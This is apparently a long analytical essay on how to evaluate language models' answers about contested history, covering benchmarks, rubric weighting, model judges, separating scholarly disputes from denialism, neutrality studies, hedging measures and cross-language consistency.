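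The criteria for "evidentiary reasoning" may still favor one side of a scholarly dispute, because they reward conclusions that are reliable and "academically consensual". For example, historians have long disagreed about how far the examinations let men from ordinary families rise. Rewarding answers for using records of candidates' family backgrounds, rather than for concluding that the examinations did let such men rise, would avoid favoring one side. The test is public, so specialists could check each criterion, but nobody seems to have published such a check.

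Most of the marks are for knowledge. If each criterion carries the standard value for its category, about 62% of the points outside the essays are for organising facts, 19% for academic style and 9% for evidentiary reasoning.

Only 97 criteria, worth about 1.5% of those points, cover setting out and connecting scholars' views. Most models met between 2% and 12% of these criteria, and the best met 23%. The paper interprets these results as a failure to resolve conflicting historical records. But the criteria require recent research and the views of particular scholars, so a model could miss them simply because it had not encountered that work.

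### The Polish school-leaving examination

Models look far better in the study by Trzoss and colleagues, who gave eight of them Poland's history exam papers from 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each paper is worth 60 points, 15 of them for an essay. The models answered every short question three times and wrote on all three essay topics, although pupils choose only one. The answers were marked using the official scheme, and an experienced examiner checked the marks.

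Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while pupils averaged 44.1%. Every model placed at or above the 94th percentile of pupils. Seven of the eight models scored almost full marks on the essays, so the differences between them came mainly from the short questions.

About 8% of the short answers received no marks, and Trzoss and colleagues found two recurrent errors among them. The first is reasoning from a source's content instead of analysing the source. Their example, which six of the eight models got wrong every time, is a question about two extracts from a chronicle. The example is awkward because candidates had to use information from both extracts to decide which describes later events, so comparing the content was part of the task.

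The second error is misplacing events in time. In one question, models had to decide whether a source describes the fate of a military force created by a treaty quoted in another source. Models often identified the right people and ideas but put them in the wrong period or order. In another, they had to pick the oldest of three documents. Several models recognised all three but could not put them in order. The rubric for 1914 gives two points for chronology because an answer that puts Russia's mobilisation before the ultimatum also gets the causes wrong.

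### Are open-ended questions harder?

Hutchinson's *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (2026) compares five history benchmarks and reports that scores fall sharply when models cannot have seen the questions in training, when the questions cover non-Western history, or when they are open-ended rather than multiple choice. Hutchinson concludes that frontier models cannot do historical reasoning.

The Polish results support part of this. Six of the eight models did worse on Polish history than on world history, by 2.3 to 10.8 percentage points, although the best two showed almost no gap. The papers and official answers are online, so the models may have seen the questions before, and the results cannot show whether they had.

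The essay scores contradict the claim about open-ended questions, since most models did best on the essays. Models also score low on some closed questions, as in the four-option test by Hauser and colleagues. In *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning*, GPT-4o scored 18.6% on specialist questions spanning 29 languages. Both results involve old models, but they suggest that obscure material lowers scores in any format.

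The marking scheme matters at least as much as the format. A Polish essay can earn nearly full marks without including any particular fact, while a ProHist-Bench answer must include dozens of specific facts. The word "reasoning" also means different things in different tests. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks, found that roughly half test abstract qualities such as reasoning without a clear, uncontested definition.

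The fairest way to measure the effect of format is to vary it while keeping the questions the same, as *Chronologic* did. It took model-written answers that had scored below 0.5 and asked the same models to choose between each one and a genuine answer. The reasoning models chose the genuine answer 71% to 84% of the time. Writing a good answer was therefore harder than recognising one, as Hutchinson argues, even though the difference did not show in the Polish essays.

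### How Chronologic scores several valid answers

Chronologic's 866 questions draw on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930 and ask for answers that someone of the time might have given. One asks how central Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, according to the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians had taken the initiative before Macaulay's famous memorandum. One of the wrong answers comes from an 1882 colonial commission that credited Macaulay's advocacy, and it would have been right if the question had asked for the commission's view.

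For 520 simpler questions, a model judge compares the answer with a genuine one, with neither labeled. The answer passes if the judge rates it at least as good as the genuine one. The other 346 questions have too many acceptable answers for this comparison, so the researchers built a scale for each of them.

They began with one or more genuine answers and three to seven flawed ones. The judge compared every pair, in both orders, and chose the one that better fitted the context. A Bradley-Terry model, which works like a chess rating, converted the results into a strength *θ* for each answer. The chance that answer *i* beats answer *j* is:

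P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ))

If two answers are equally strong, each wins half the time. If one answer's strength is higher by 1, it wins 73% of the time. The judge compares a model's new answer with every answer on the scale, and the results determine the new answer's strength.

To convert strengths into scores, the researchers needed to know how much good answers differ. For 80 questions they had several genuine answers, so they could remove one and score it as if a model had written it. They set the scale so that genuine answers average 0.90. On the writing tasks, GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 out of 100, GPT-6 Astra 71.4 and GPT-4o 26.0. Six human readers then judged 90 pairs of answers. They agreed with one another 66.7% of the time and with the scale 68.9% of the time, so the scale was about as reliable as a single reader.

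Evaluators could score essays about 1914 in the same way. They could collect strong essays by historians who disagree, add flawed essays for each conclusion, and ask which of two essays handles its evidence better. Removing one historian's essay from the set and scoring it would show how much good work varies. But evaluators would have to change how the judge is guided, because Chronologic often shows its judge a genuine answer, and a judge guided by an essay that follows Fischer might mark down one that follows McMeekin.

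### Rubrics that hide a preference

The weights in a rubric can favour one conclusion even if no criterion refers to it. Suppose a rubric for answers about 1914 gives three points for criticising sources and four for answering counter-evidence. An answer that earns only the three source points would lose by a point to an otherwise equal answer that earns only the four for counter-evidence. If sources were worth five points, the first answer would win. If answers that blame Germany tend to be stronger on sources, because the German document series is such a good example of distortion, raising that weight would also favour blaming Germany.

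Leaving out the weights makes this worse, because the judge then applies its own. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, gave six models pairs of answers with the result on each criterion already filled in. The models had to declare a pair undecided if each answer was better on at least one criterion, but they still chose a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such cases. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, every choice that stayed the same favoured the answer that had won on more criteria, even though the instructions banned counting up criteria.

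Three models with reasoning switched on made the error in only two of 9,720 judgements. But reasoning cannot supply a weighting that the rubric leaves out. When GPT-6.1-Sol judged full answers under a rubric that gave no weights, it did not state the assumption behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 cases.

Pan, Xia and colleagues recommend declaring a winner only if it wins under every weighting the rubric allows. For history, evaluators could publish a range of weights historians consider reasonable and report as undecided any pair whose winner depends on the weights. This would not remove bias in the wording of the criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the text of a rubric, without any answer, could predict judges' outputs in two benchmarks.

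### Fluent essays and weak arguments

Some of the Polish essay topics proposed a thesis that pupils were expected to reject, at least in part. One such thesis was that wars with Turkey were the main cause of Poland's decline in the seventeenth century. GPT-5.4 agreed with the thesis in 66.7% of its essays on these topics, and Claude 3.7 in 11.1%. Yet essays that took the wrong side averaged 14.68 points out of 15, almost the same as the 14.69 for those that took the expected side. Trzoss and colleagues conclude that the marking scheme rewards fluency over historical thinking.

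The equal marks could also mean that the scheme is working. Asking which wars did most damage means weighing causes, so an essay could argue for the Turkish wars if it dealt properly with the Swedish invasion of the 1650s. A rubric of the kind proposed here should give that essay a high mark and give a low mark to any essay that ignores Sweden, however well it reads.

The marks can't show which explanation is right, because the essays reach different conclusions. To find out, evaluators would have to compare strong and weak cases for the same conclusion. They could take a good essay and either remove its response to the best counter-evidence or replace a real document with an invented one, while keeping the prose equally polished. If graders give both versions the same mark, they are rewarding style.

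Model judges also tend to give similar marks on every criterion, even when an answer is plainly worse on some, according to *Curse of Knowledge* (2025). Good prose could therefore raise the mark for sourcing. Marking each criterion separately reduces this effect but requires more calls to the judge. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) warns that naming the criteria can also lead judges to ignore everything else.

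### Can opposed historians agree on a rubric?

Historians also differ about what counts as a good argument. An economic historian may want an estimate of how much a fall in workers' incomes reduced spending, while a social historian may learn more from workers' letters. A rubric that requires a number therefore favours the economic historian's kind of argument, just as requiring close reading of a text favours the social historian's.

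Historians in different fields share some standards. *Collections* (2025), a historian's essay about the profession, describes source criticism and historical reasoning as training that all historians need, distinct from the skills of a particular field. Evaluators could limit the common rubric to these shared skills and let specialists add criteria for each subject. The common rubric may then be too easy to satisfy. Nearly all historians would agree that an answer shouldn't invent documents, but that rule doesn't separate a good answer from a mediocre one.

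The best reply to the charge of hidden bias would be to have historians from opposed camps approve the same rubric before anyone sees the models' answers. Nobody appears to have tried this for a test of language models. ProHist-Bench had several historians check each question, but it did not choose them for their opposing views, and it settled some disputes by majority vote, which could exclude a minority school's view. The nearest precedent is the textbook study in which Israelis and Palestinians applied the same categories.

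School examinations have a similar procedure, though without opposed camps. For AQA's *Paper 1 Section B/A Conflict and tension* (2021), on the First World War, a panel of teachers considered the draft mark scheme, and examiners amended it at meetings where they agreed how to apply it. If McMeekin and Krumeich held such a meeting, they would soon find any criterion that only one of them could satisfy.

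Their approval would still need testing. Each camp could write essays for its own conclusion, and graders from both camps could mark all of them without knowing who wrote them. If the scores of similarly good essays have a standard deviation of about two points, evaluators would need roughly 63 essays for each conclusion to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point bias. That is a lot of work for one question, but evaluators could reuse the essays as a scale for scoring later models.

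## When an answer should treat a dispute as real, and when it should take a side

The four views on scoring disagree first about even-handed answers. Supporters of a reference account treat such an answer as a fault, as the grades in HistoricalMisinfo show, while supporters of coverage treat it as the aim. Each side is right about some questions, so evaluators have to separate scholarly disputes from denial before they grade anything. The other two views require the same step. Evaluators who match answers to the distribution of opinion have to decide whose opinions count, and those who check the use of evidence have to know whether an answer that ignores a rival view should have included it.

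### Defenders in peer-reviewed work

The easiest test to apply is whether anyone defends the view in work that other specialists reviewed before publication. The argument about 1914 clearly passes, since McMeekin's book on Russia came out with Harvard University Press and his critics publish with similar presses. Holocaust denial fails, but an evaluator has to check who does the reviewing, because from 1980 deniers had their own periodical, the *Journal of Historical Review*, which looked like an academic journal.

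The Armenian genocide is a harder case. The Ottoman government deported its Armenian population from 1915, and hundreds of thousands of people died in massacres and on the marches. Most specialists call this genocide, and Turkey's government rejects the term. In a 2005 book from the University of Utah Press, the political scientist Guenter Lewy accepted the enormous loss of life but argued that the evidence does not show a government plan to exterminate the Armenians. His view therefore passes the test of scholarly publication, even though most specialists reject it.

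If no scholar has defended a view in peer-reviewed work, that is strong evidence that the view is outside scholarship. One or two defenders are weak evidence that the field is divided, because a book needs to persuade only an editor and a few referees to be published.

### Agreement among historians who are free to disagree

Aviezer Tucker, a philosopher of history, gives a more demanding test in *Our Knowledge of the Past* (2004). He argues that agreement is a sign of knowledge when the people who agree are numerous, uncoerced and so varied that shared knowledge is the only likely explanation. Historians of different nations, religions and politics who reach the same conclusion probably did so because of the evidence, while those who answer to one government may have agreed for another reason, such as coercion.

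Agreement among historians is much stronger evidence when they reach their views independently. Suppose each historian has a 70% chance of endorsing a claim if it is true and a 30% chance if it is false. Ten independent endorsements are then (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800, times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If a censor would have made all ten endorse it either way, the ratio is 1 and their agreement is not evidence for the claim.

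An evaluator should have given no weight to the unanimity of Soviet accounts of the Katyn massacre, because for decades nobody in the Soviet Union could safely publish a different account. In 1940 the Soviet secret police shot about 22,000 Polish officers and other prisoners, many of them in Katyn forest. Official Soviet histories blamed the Germans until 1990, when Mikhail Gorbachev's government admitted Soviet responsibility.

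The famine of 1932–33 in Soviet Ukraine is a hard case because Russia and Ukraine have both taken official positions on whether it was genocide, which makes agreement among scholars inside either country hard to interpret. Russia's government rejects the genocide description, and in 2021 Russian courts ordered the closure of Memorial, the country's best-known organisation for research on Soviet repression. A Ukrainian law of 2006 recognises the famine as genocide and declares public denial of this unlawful.

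Historians elsewhere have been free to disagree, and they do. Norman Naimark, at Stanford, argues that the famine was genocide. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft, who worked in Britain and Australia, found no evidence that Stalin set out to starve Ukrainians, though they held his policies responsible for the deaths. The dispute over intent is real, unlike the one over whether a famine happened at all, which Soviet officials denied for decades. Because one topic can include both kinds of dispute, an evaluator should apply the test to each claim separately.

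An evaluator who ignores every historian working in Russia and Ukraine excludes many of the people who know the archives best. It is better to give their agreement less weight but still consider their arguments, which historians elsewhere can check against the documents.

### Honest use of sources: Irving v Penguin Books and Lipstadt

A court in London faced the same problem in 2000. David Irving, a British writer on the Nazi period, had sued the American historian Deborah Lipstadt and her publisher, Penguin, for libel after she called him a Holocaust denier. Under English law, the defendants had to prove that her charges were substantially true. Mr Justice Gray judged Irving's treatment of the evidence by the standard of an objective, fair-minded historian, and said it was not his task to decide what had happened under the Nazis.

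Richard Evans, who would later tell the BBC that Serbia started the First World War, was an expert witness for the defence. He and two assistants spent about two years checking Irving's references against the documents. One document was Heinrich Himmler's telephone log for 30 November 1941, which has a note that a transport of Jews from Berlin was not to be liquidated. Irving had presented the note as proof that Hitler forbade the killing of Jews in general, but it concerned only that transport and did not mention Hitler.

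Gray found many distortions of this sort. He observed that they all tended to exonerate Hitler, and that genuine mistakes would not have been so consistent. He ruled for Lipstadt, although he praised Irving's knowledge as a military historian. Counting Irving's supporters or checking his archival experience would not have exposed the distortions.

The argument from consistency is statistical. If an honest error is equally likely to help either side, ten errors will all help the same side about once in 512 times. This holds only if the checker samples references at random, because a hostile reader who looks for errors in one direction will find them. The safeguard against this in Irving's case was that he could answer each charge in court.

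Fritz Fischer's work on 1914 is hard to judge by this test. As Strachan complains, Fischer used his evidence selectively, and his selections also consistently favoured one conclusion, German guilt. Judged on that consistency alone, he would look uncomfortably similar to Irving. The difference is that his critics mostly accepted that his documents existed and argued about what they meant. Evaluators should exclude a case that depends on misquoted or invented evidence, and treat selective emphasis as an ordinary weakness that other historians can correct.

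Checking references also tests only the author's reliability, since an honest historian could defend the same claim with better evidence. And few evaluators can spend two years on one writer. It makes sense to look first for defenders whose work has been reviewed, then ask whether the people who agree were free to disagree, and check footnotes only for views that remain doubtful. To check Lewy's argument, for example, an evaluator would have to read the Ottoman documents or rely on specialists who have.

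### Wikipedia's rule of due weight

Wikipedia's editors make these decisions under a rule called due weight. An article should represent all significant views that reliable sources have published, in proportion to their prominence in those sources, regardless of what editors or the general public believe. Under a rule of thumb in the policy from Jimmy Wales, the site's co-founder, an editor should be able to support a majority view from standard reference works and name prominent supporters of a significant minority view. A view that only a tiny minority holds doesn't belong in Wikipedia, except perhaps in an article about that view.

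An article on the outbreak of the First World War would therefore give the Freemason theory no space. The exception for articles about fringe views is useful for chatbots too. If a user asks what people who blame the Freemasons believe, a good answer describes the theory and explains that no evidence supports it, so a grader would be wrong to penalise every mention of the theory.

Wikidata, the database from which Fane and Surdeanu took their disputed facts, can hold many conflicting worldviews but marks statements with scholarly consensus as preferred, as Doğan and Patel-Schneider (2025) explain in *A Multi-Axial Mindset for Ontology Design*. Its entry for Earth dates the planet's origin to about 4.5 billion years ago and notes that Young Earth creationists dispute this. Anyone who builds a test from such labels has to check who disputes each claim, because a claim gets the same label whether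 creationists or geologists dispute it.

To apply due weight, someone still has to decide which sources are reliable. Tucker's condition about coercion is the best protection against a state that publishes official histories in bulk.

### Should the answer say which view is stronger?

When a dispute is real, an answer can just describe it or also judge which side is stronger. Historians usually judge. If a student asks whether the case against Germany is stronger than the case against Russia and gets two neutral summaries, she may conclude that the cases are equally strong. Leaving out a verdict also doesn't keep the model's judgement out of the answer, because that judgement already shaped which arguments and documents were included. If the answer gives a verdict with reasons, the student can at least challenge them.

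The case for restraint is that a popular model may give the same verdict to millions of people, while one historian's verdict competes with those of other historians. This would matter even if the verdict were reasonable because, as Tucker argues, agreement is informative only if people reach it separately. If students take their view of 1914 from one model and some of them become historians, their later agreement will be much weaker evidence about 1914.

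Users may also be influenced without realising it. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which conversations with models changed people's political attitudes, including one in which nobody intended to persuade them. The direction of the influence could depend on which company's model they use. In the Polish essays that Trzoss and colleagues studied, GPT-5.4 accepted doubtful theses six times as often as Claude 3.7.

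How far a model should hold back from taking a side depends on what the historians disagree about. Whether Russia had a workable plan for partial mobilisation is a question of evidence, so a model can reasonably judge that one reading fits the documents better. How to divide the blame for the First World War depends partly on values, so a model's verdict adds one more preference to the dispute and spreads it to a very large number of people. A good default would be for the model to judge the claims that evidence can decide, and to leave the division of blame to the user unless she asks for an opinion.

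### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 version told them to describe significant views fairly, make clear how much support each has and allocate attention accordingly, which is close to due weight.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announced a version organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of. Supporting human agency means helping people better understand and choose for themselves.

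These values can conflict in a historical dispute. If a model finds the case against Germany stronger, honesty is a reason to say so, but agency may be a reason to let the user work it out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases.

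Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests political even-handedness with pairs of requests for help with the same contested issue from opposite political positions. A model then compares the two answers. The tested model scores well if it is equally thorough and willing in both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed on 95% of the pairs, but it acknowledged opposing arguments in only 28% of its answers. For Claude Opus 4.1, the figures were 94% and 46%.

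The method rewards a model for arguing both sides equally well, which would suit a debate about July 1914. But a model that argued equally well for and against the reality of the Holocaust would also score perfectly, so the test works only after someone has chosen real disputes. Similarly, under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should be reticent mainly where informed people differ over values or ambiguous evidence, and should speak plainly where the evidence is clear. Stray and colleagues object that the companies' neutrality tests cover only the American liberal–conservative divide and don't include human ratings of the answers.

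### The US rule on historical accuracy

US government purchasing rules address part of this question. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order requires models that federal agencies buy to be neutral and nonpartisan, to "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and to acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

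The White House budget office (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). New contracts must include the two principles, and vendors must supply an acceptable-use policy, model documentation, user resources and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies can also ask for bias tests, scores on ambiguous questions, and the instructions a model follows when information is contradictory or open to interpretation. The memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

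OMB does not define historical accuracy or set a test for it. The condition for acknowledging uncertainty suits disputed facts but not interpretive questions, where the information may be complete and consistent. A vendor could argue that a model may state one school's view of the New Deal as settled, because none of the information about the New Deal is contradictory. A critic could reply that such an answer breaks the neutrality rule, and the memorandum does not resolve the argument.

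Enforcement is also weak. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, points out that vendors can evaluate themselves and that agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". A coalition that includes her organisation told OMB that xAI's Grok had repeated Holocaust denial talking points, but she writes that the government kept expanding its use of Grok. If a rule on historical accuracy cannot deal with this case, it is unlikely to help with disputed questions such as those about the New Deal.

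### Do neutrality and breadth coincide?

Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a correlation of −0.41 between political neutrality and OvertonScore, their measure of coverage. This suggests that neutral answers don't tend to include more views, which makes restraint harder to defend. But with only seven models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.89 to 0.50, so the true relationship could be strongly negative, absent or moderately positive. The ranking of models also changed with the questions. OpenAI's o4-mini did best on the 15 political questions behind this correlation but had the lowest weighted score on the other 45. The evidence better supports Poole-Dayan and colleagues' conclusion that neutrality and breadth are different things.

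Stray and colleagues ran a much larger study that points the other way. They asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on 20 policy issues and had them rate answers to questions taken from Reddit. Some were five models' default answers. Others argued for one side, and "balanced" answers gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging reasonable disagreement.

They define the most neutral answer in two steps. They keep every answer that no alternative could improve on for one side without losing approval from the other, then pick the one with the smallest gap between the sides. Suppose three answers get these approval scores:

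| Answer | Approval from one side | Approval from the other |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 |

C has no gap, but it is ruled out because both sides prefer B. B then beats A because B's gap is smaller. This prevents a bland answer that both sides dislike equally from counting as neutral.

The balanced answers won most often. The two sides' approval of them differed by less than 5% on average. People's approval of them was less than 10% lower than their approval of answers that took only their own side. An answer that includes more views can therefore also seem neutral, at least when it is designed to. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared models' ordinary answers, which may explain much of the difference between the studies.

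Neither result transfers directly to history. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose issues that depend on values and left out questions of fact. Approval is a reasonable way to judge answers about carbon taxes, but if half the raters were Holocaust deniers, the same method could reward false balance. The balanced answers also presented only two sides and never gave a verdict, so the study cannot show how people would react to a fair account that concludes in favour of one view. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that developers can only approximate neutrality, and acknowledges that even this involves trade-offs.

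### Why counting hedging words is a poor measure

Whether or not evaluators want models to take sides, they need a way to detect misplaced certainty. The simplest is to count hedging words such as "may", "perhaps" and "possibly". *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on auditing models, uses such a count in one experiment. An auditing model searches for contested subjects on which more than 33% of GPT-4o-mini's answers contain none of the listed words, on the assumption that a well-calibrated model would hedge at least 67% of the time. The auditor's instructions suggest questions such as what mainly caused the Bronze Age collapse.

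The auditing method is designed to avoid reporting patterns that are due to chance, and it does this well. It found about 12 patterns per run, and nearly all of them appeared again when the researchers asked new questions. This shows that the words are consistently missing, but not that the answers were overconfident.

One answer about 1914 might read, "Fischer held that Germany planned the war. Few historians now accept this, and many blame Berlin and Vienna for a reckless gamble." It describes the dispute accurately but contains none of those three words. Another might read, "Germany, perhaps the strongest power in Europe, planned the war." It passes because it contains "perhaps", even though the word qualifies Germany's strength rather than the disputed claim that Germany planned the war.

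Length also distorts the count, because a model could improve its score just by writing more. If each sentence has an independent 5% chance of containing a hedging word, a five-sentence answer will have none 77% of the time, and a 30-sentence answer will have none 21% of the time.

Hedging words are also a weak guide to whether a model is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but hedging scored only 0.56 at separating right answers from wrong ones. On that scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

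This is partly because hedging is a matter of style. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found more hedging in German than in Chinese articles on applied linguistics, and a decline in hedging in the journal *Science* between 1997 and 2021. A model can copy such habits. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model trained on Classical Chinese that expressed uncertainty more often on familiar kinds of question (8.3%) than on unfamiliar ones (3.5%). In the texts it learned from, ministers often call themselves foolish and ignorant before giving a confident answer. The comparison comes from seven stages of one training run, so it is only suggestive.

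A model judge can read for meaning, but its instructions may not distinguish expressing doubt from covering several views. The five-point hedging scale in *Jagged Judges* (2026) counts opposing arguments as hedging, along with caveats and statements of uncertainty. An answer that fully explained Fischer, Clark and McMeekin would score 4 or 5, and so would a vague one. A low score doesn't indicate a better answer, because the answer may have presented one historian's view and left out the others.

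Checking certainty claim by claim would be more useful. Historians could mark each claim in an answer as settled or disputed, and graders could then count how often the model states a disputed claim as settled and how often it casts doubt on a settled one. A model that hedged everything would avoid the first error but make the second very often.

### A study that could settle the question

The tests for a real dispute need to be checked against specialists' judgement. Historians from opposed camps and several countries could sort a few hundred claims, including some about countries that restrict research, into settled, disputed and denialist. Without seeing the results, other assessors would test the same claims by asking whether a position has defenders in peer-reviewed work, whether historians who agree do so freely, and whether sources are used honestly. Comparing the two sets of results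 would show where each test fails and whether the tests that take the least effort are accurate enough for most questions.

Whether models should give verdicts depends on how the verdicts affect readers. Researchers could take disputes that the historians had classed as real and write three versions of each answer. One would set out the rival accounts, another would add how many historians hold each, and the last would add a reasoned verdict for a side chosen by coin toss. Some weeks after reading one version, readers would state their own view and give the best argument against it. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share who can do both would take about 1,560 readers per version, fewer in total than Stray and colleagues recruited.

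If readers drift towards whichever side was chosen by coin flip and forget the other, models should give a verdict only when asked. The case for this restraint is much weaker if readers who saw a verdict can still argue the other side and their opinions stay as varied as other readers'.

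## Whether scores hold across languages, wordings and judges

All four scoring methods assume that a model answers a question similarly each time and that graders can tell what kind of answer it gave. If a chatbot explains Fischer's argument in English but omits it in German, a single coverage score means little. The best evidence on this comes from questions about disputed facts, because graders can easily check whether an answer includes a particular name.

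### Twenty-one inventions in twelve languages

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked 11 models about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries. These included radio, the aeroplane (the Wright brothers or the Brazilian Alberto Santos-Dumont) and movable type (Johannes Gutenberg or Bi Sheng, who worked in China four centuries earlier). Some questions were open, such as "Who invented the radio?", while others named two claimants and asked which of them it was. The researchers put the questions into twelve languages, nine of them European, and sent each of the resulting 1,380 prompts to each model five times. A model judge then coded 75,896 answers on a three-level scale:

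| Level | What the answer does | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Presents one claimant as settled fact and names no rival | 4.6% |
| Partial | Names a main claimant and at least one rival, or mentions that credit is disputed | 34.9% |
| Contested | Presents the question of credit as genuinely open | 60.5% |

These models look much better than the four that Fane and Surdeanu tested on Wikidata claims, none of which reliably acknowledged disputes. But their overall rate of single-name answers, 4.6%, is low partly because only 252 of the 1,380 prompts were open questions. Models gave a single name in 11.2% of answers to open questions, compared with 3.1% when the question named a rival. If both kinds of question had counted equally, the overall rate would have been about 7%.

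The mix of questions also distorts the comparison between inventions. Models gave a single name in 23.6% of answers about insulin and 0.8% of answers about radio, but a third of the insulin questions were open, compared with one in 15 of the radio questions. Some of the gap is probably real, since a third of the calculus questions were also open and no answer about calculus credited just one person.

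A higher level on the scale is not always better. Only 8.7% of answers about the periodic table treated the credit as fully open, while 82.3% named a main claimant and mentioned a rival. Dmitri Mendeleev has the stronger claim, so the second kind of answer is arguably right. A model that called every dispute wide open would create false balance.

### How much the language matters

The models named Popov in 85% of answers in Russian and 48% of answers in the other languages. Bi Sheng appeared in 98% of answers in Chinese and 79% of the rest, and Santos-Dumont in 81% of answers in Portuguese and 66% of the rest. Marconi and the Wright brothers appeared in at least 98% of answers whether or not the question was in their own language. If an evaluator's list for radio contained only Marconi and Popov, the same models would average about 0.92 coverage in Russian and 0.73 in the other languages.

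Guey and colleagues estimated the effect for all the claimants together, adjusting for answer length, question form and each claimant's prominence. The odds that an answer names a claimant are the probability that it does divided by the probability that it does not. Asking in the claimant's own language multiplied these odds by 1.80 (the odds ratio, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.33 to 2.43). That would raise a claimant who otherwise appears in half of all answers to 64%, and one who appears in 95% to only 97%. The average gain was 6.3 percentage points, so Popov is an extreme case.

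The researchers conclude that the gains go mostly to less powerful claimants from outside the English-speaking world. In the full results, however, Nicolae Paulescu, the Romanian claimant to the discovery of insulin, did no better in Romanian, and Carl Wilhelm Scheele, the Swedish claimant to the discovery of oxygen, did no better in Swedish. Evaluators can't safely predict which disputes will be sensitive to language, so they have to test each one.

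Several checks support the main result:

- Longer answers do name more people, but answers in a claimant's own language were slightly shorter than the others.
- The judge might have recognised a name more easily in its native script. Among claimants whose languages use the Latin alphabet, where the spelling stays the same, the odds ratio was still 1.49.
- Leaving out any one dispute kept it between 1.48 and 1.93, and leaving out any one model kept it between 1.71 and 1.91.
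- Adjusting for the size of each claimant's Wikipedia article in the language of the question barely changed it.

Magnetic resonance imaging served as a control because all its claimants are associated with English. Language had little effect there, although answers in English named one claimant, Peter Mansfield, four points more often. Gains of that size for other claimants are therefore weak evidence of a language effect.

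The study's main limitation is that it cannot separate the effect of asking in Russian from the effect of answering in Russian, because models replied in the language of the question 99.2% of the time. This matters to evaluators who might translate only the questions and ask for answers in English, which are easier to grade, since they would miss any effect that comes from writing in Russian. It doesn't matter to people who both ask and get answers in Russian.

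In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, four models scored the power of state and society in five countries' histories, first from English prompts and then from translated ones. The requested output stayed in English, and the models often reasoned in English too. The scores moved by only 0.3 to 0.5 points out of 10. But these are averages over four models, so opposite shifts could cancel out, and a number on a fixed scale leaves less room for change than an essay does.

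### Yes, no and four out of ten

Changing the format of a question can also change the answer. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* tested 13 models on 14 statements in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English. For each statement, the models had to answer yes or no, rate their agreement from 1 to 10, and argue about its accuracy in a short essay.

The paper reports that models frequently reversed themselves between the first two formats, for example by answering yes and then giving a low rating, but it does not count the reversals. The questions themselves may have caused some of them. The yes-or-no prompt did not allow "It depends" as an answer. One statement called the early contributions of Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's communist ruler, to the population's welfare "irrefutable". A model that accepted the contributions but objected to the word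 "irrefutable" could reasonably answer yes and then give a 4. The rating prompt also asked for "a single digit from 1 to 10", which rules out 10 if taken literally.

Language made little difference where the facts are well established. Answers in all four languages agreed almost perfectly that the wartime Antonescu regime was responsible for the crimes of the Holocaust in Romania. They diverged on statements closer to national narratives, such as the claim that population, language and culture continued in Dacia after the Romans withdrew. On that claim, the Russian answers' agreement with the overall consensus was only 0.31.

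Repeating a question word for word did not always produce the same answer. Models gave the same yes-or-no answer in all four identical runs 75% of the time in English and Hungarian, 78% in Romanian and 81% in Russian. A figure of 75% could mean that every question has a 7% chance on each run of getting a different answer from the model's usual one. It could also mean that about 29% of questions have an even chance of getting a yes or a no, while the answers to the rest never change. Evaluators need results for each question to tell these apart.

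The models are now dated, and several were small even in 2025, so these percentages are weak evidence about the systems people use at the end of 2026. In November 2026, however, Waddington described a contradiction in ChatGPT's answers about *Der Giftpilz*. In one session, the answer cited an entry about the book in the diary of Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, and she checked that the entry was real. In a later session, the answer was that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. One case cannot show how often such contradictions happen, but an evaluator who asked only once could have recorded either response as the model's answer.

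### What two judges agreed on

Graders can be inconsistent too. Guey and colleagues used two model judges from different developers, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Both coded the answers of the nine models that were not themselves judges, with these results:

| Decision | Agreement | Expected by chance | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer name this claimant? | 98.4% | about 65% | 0.95 |
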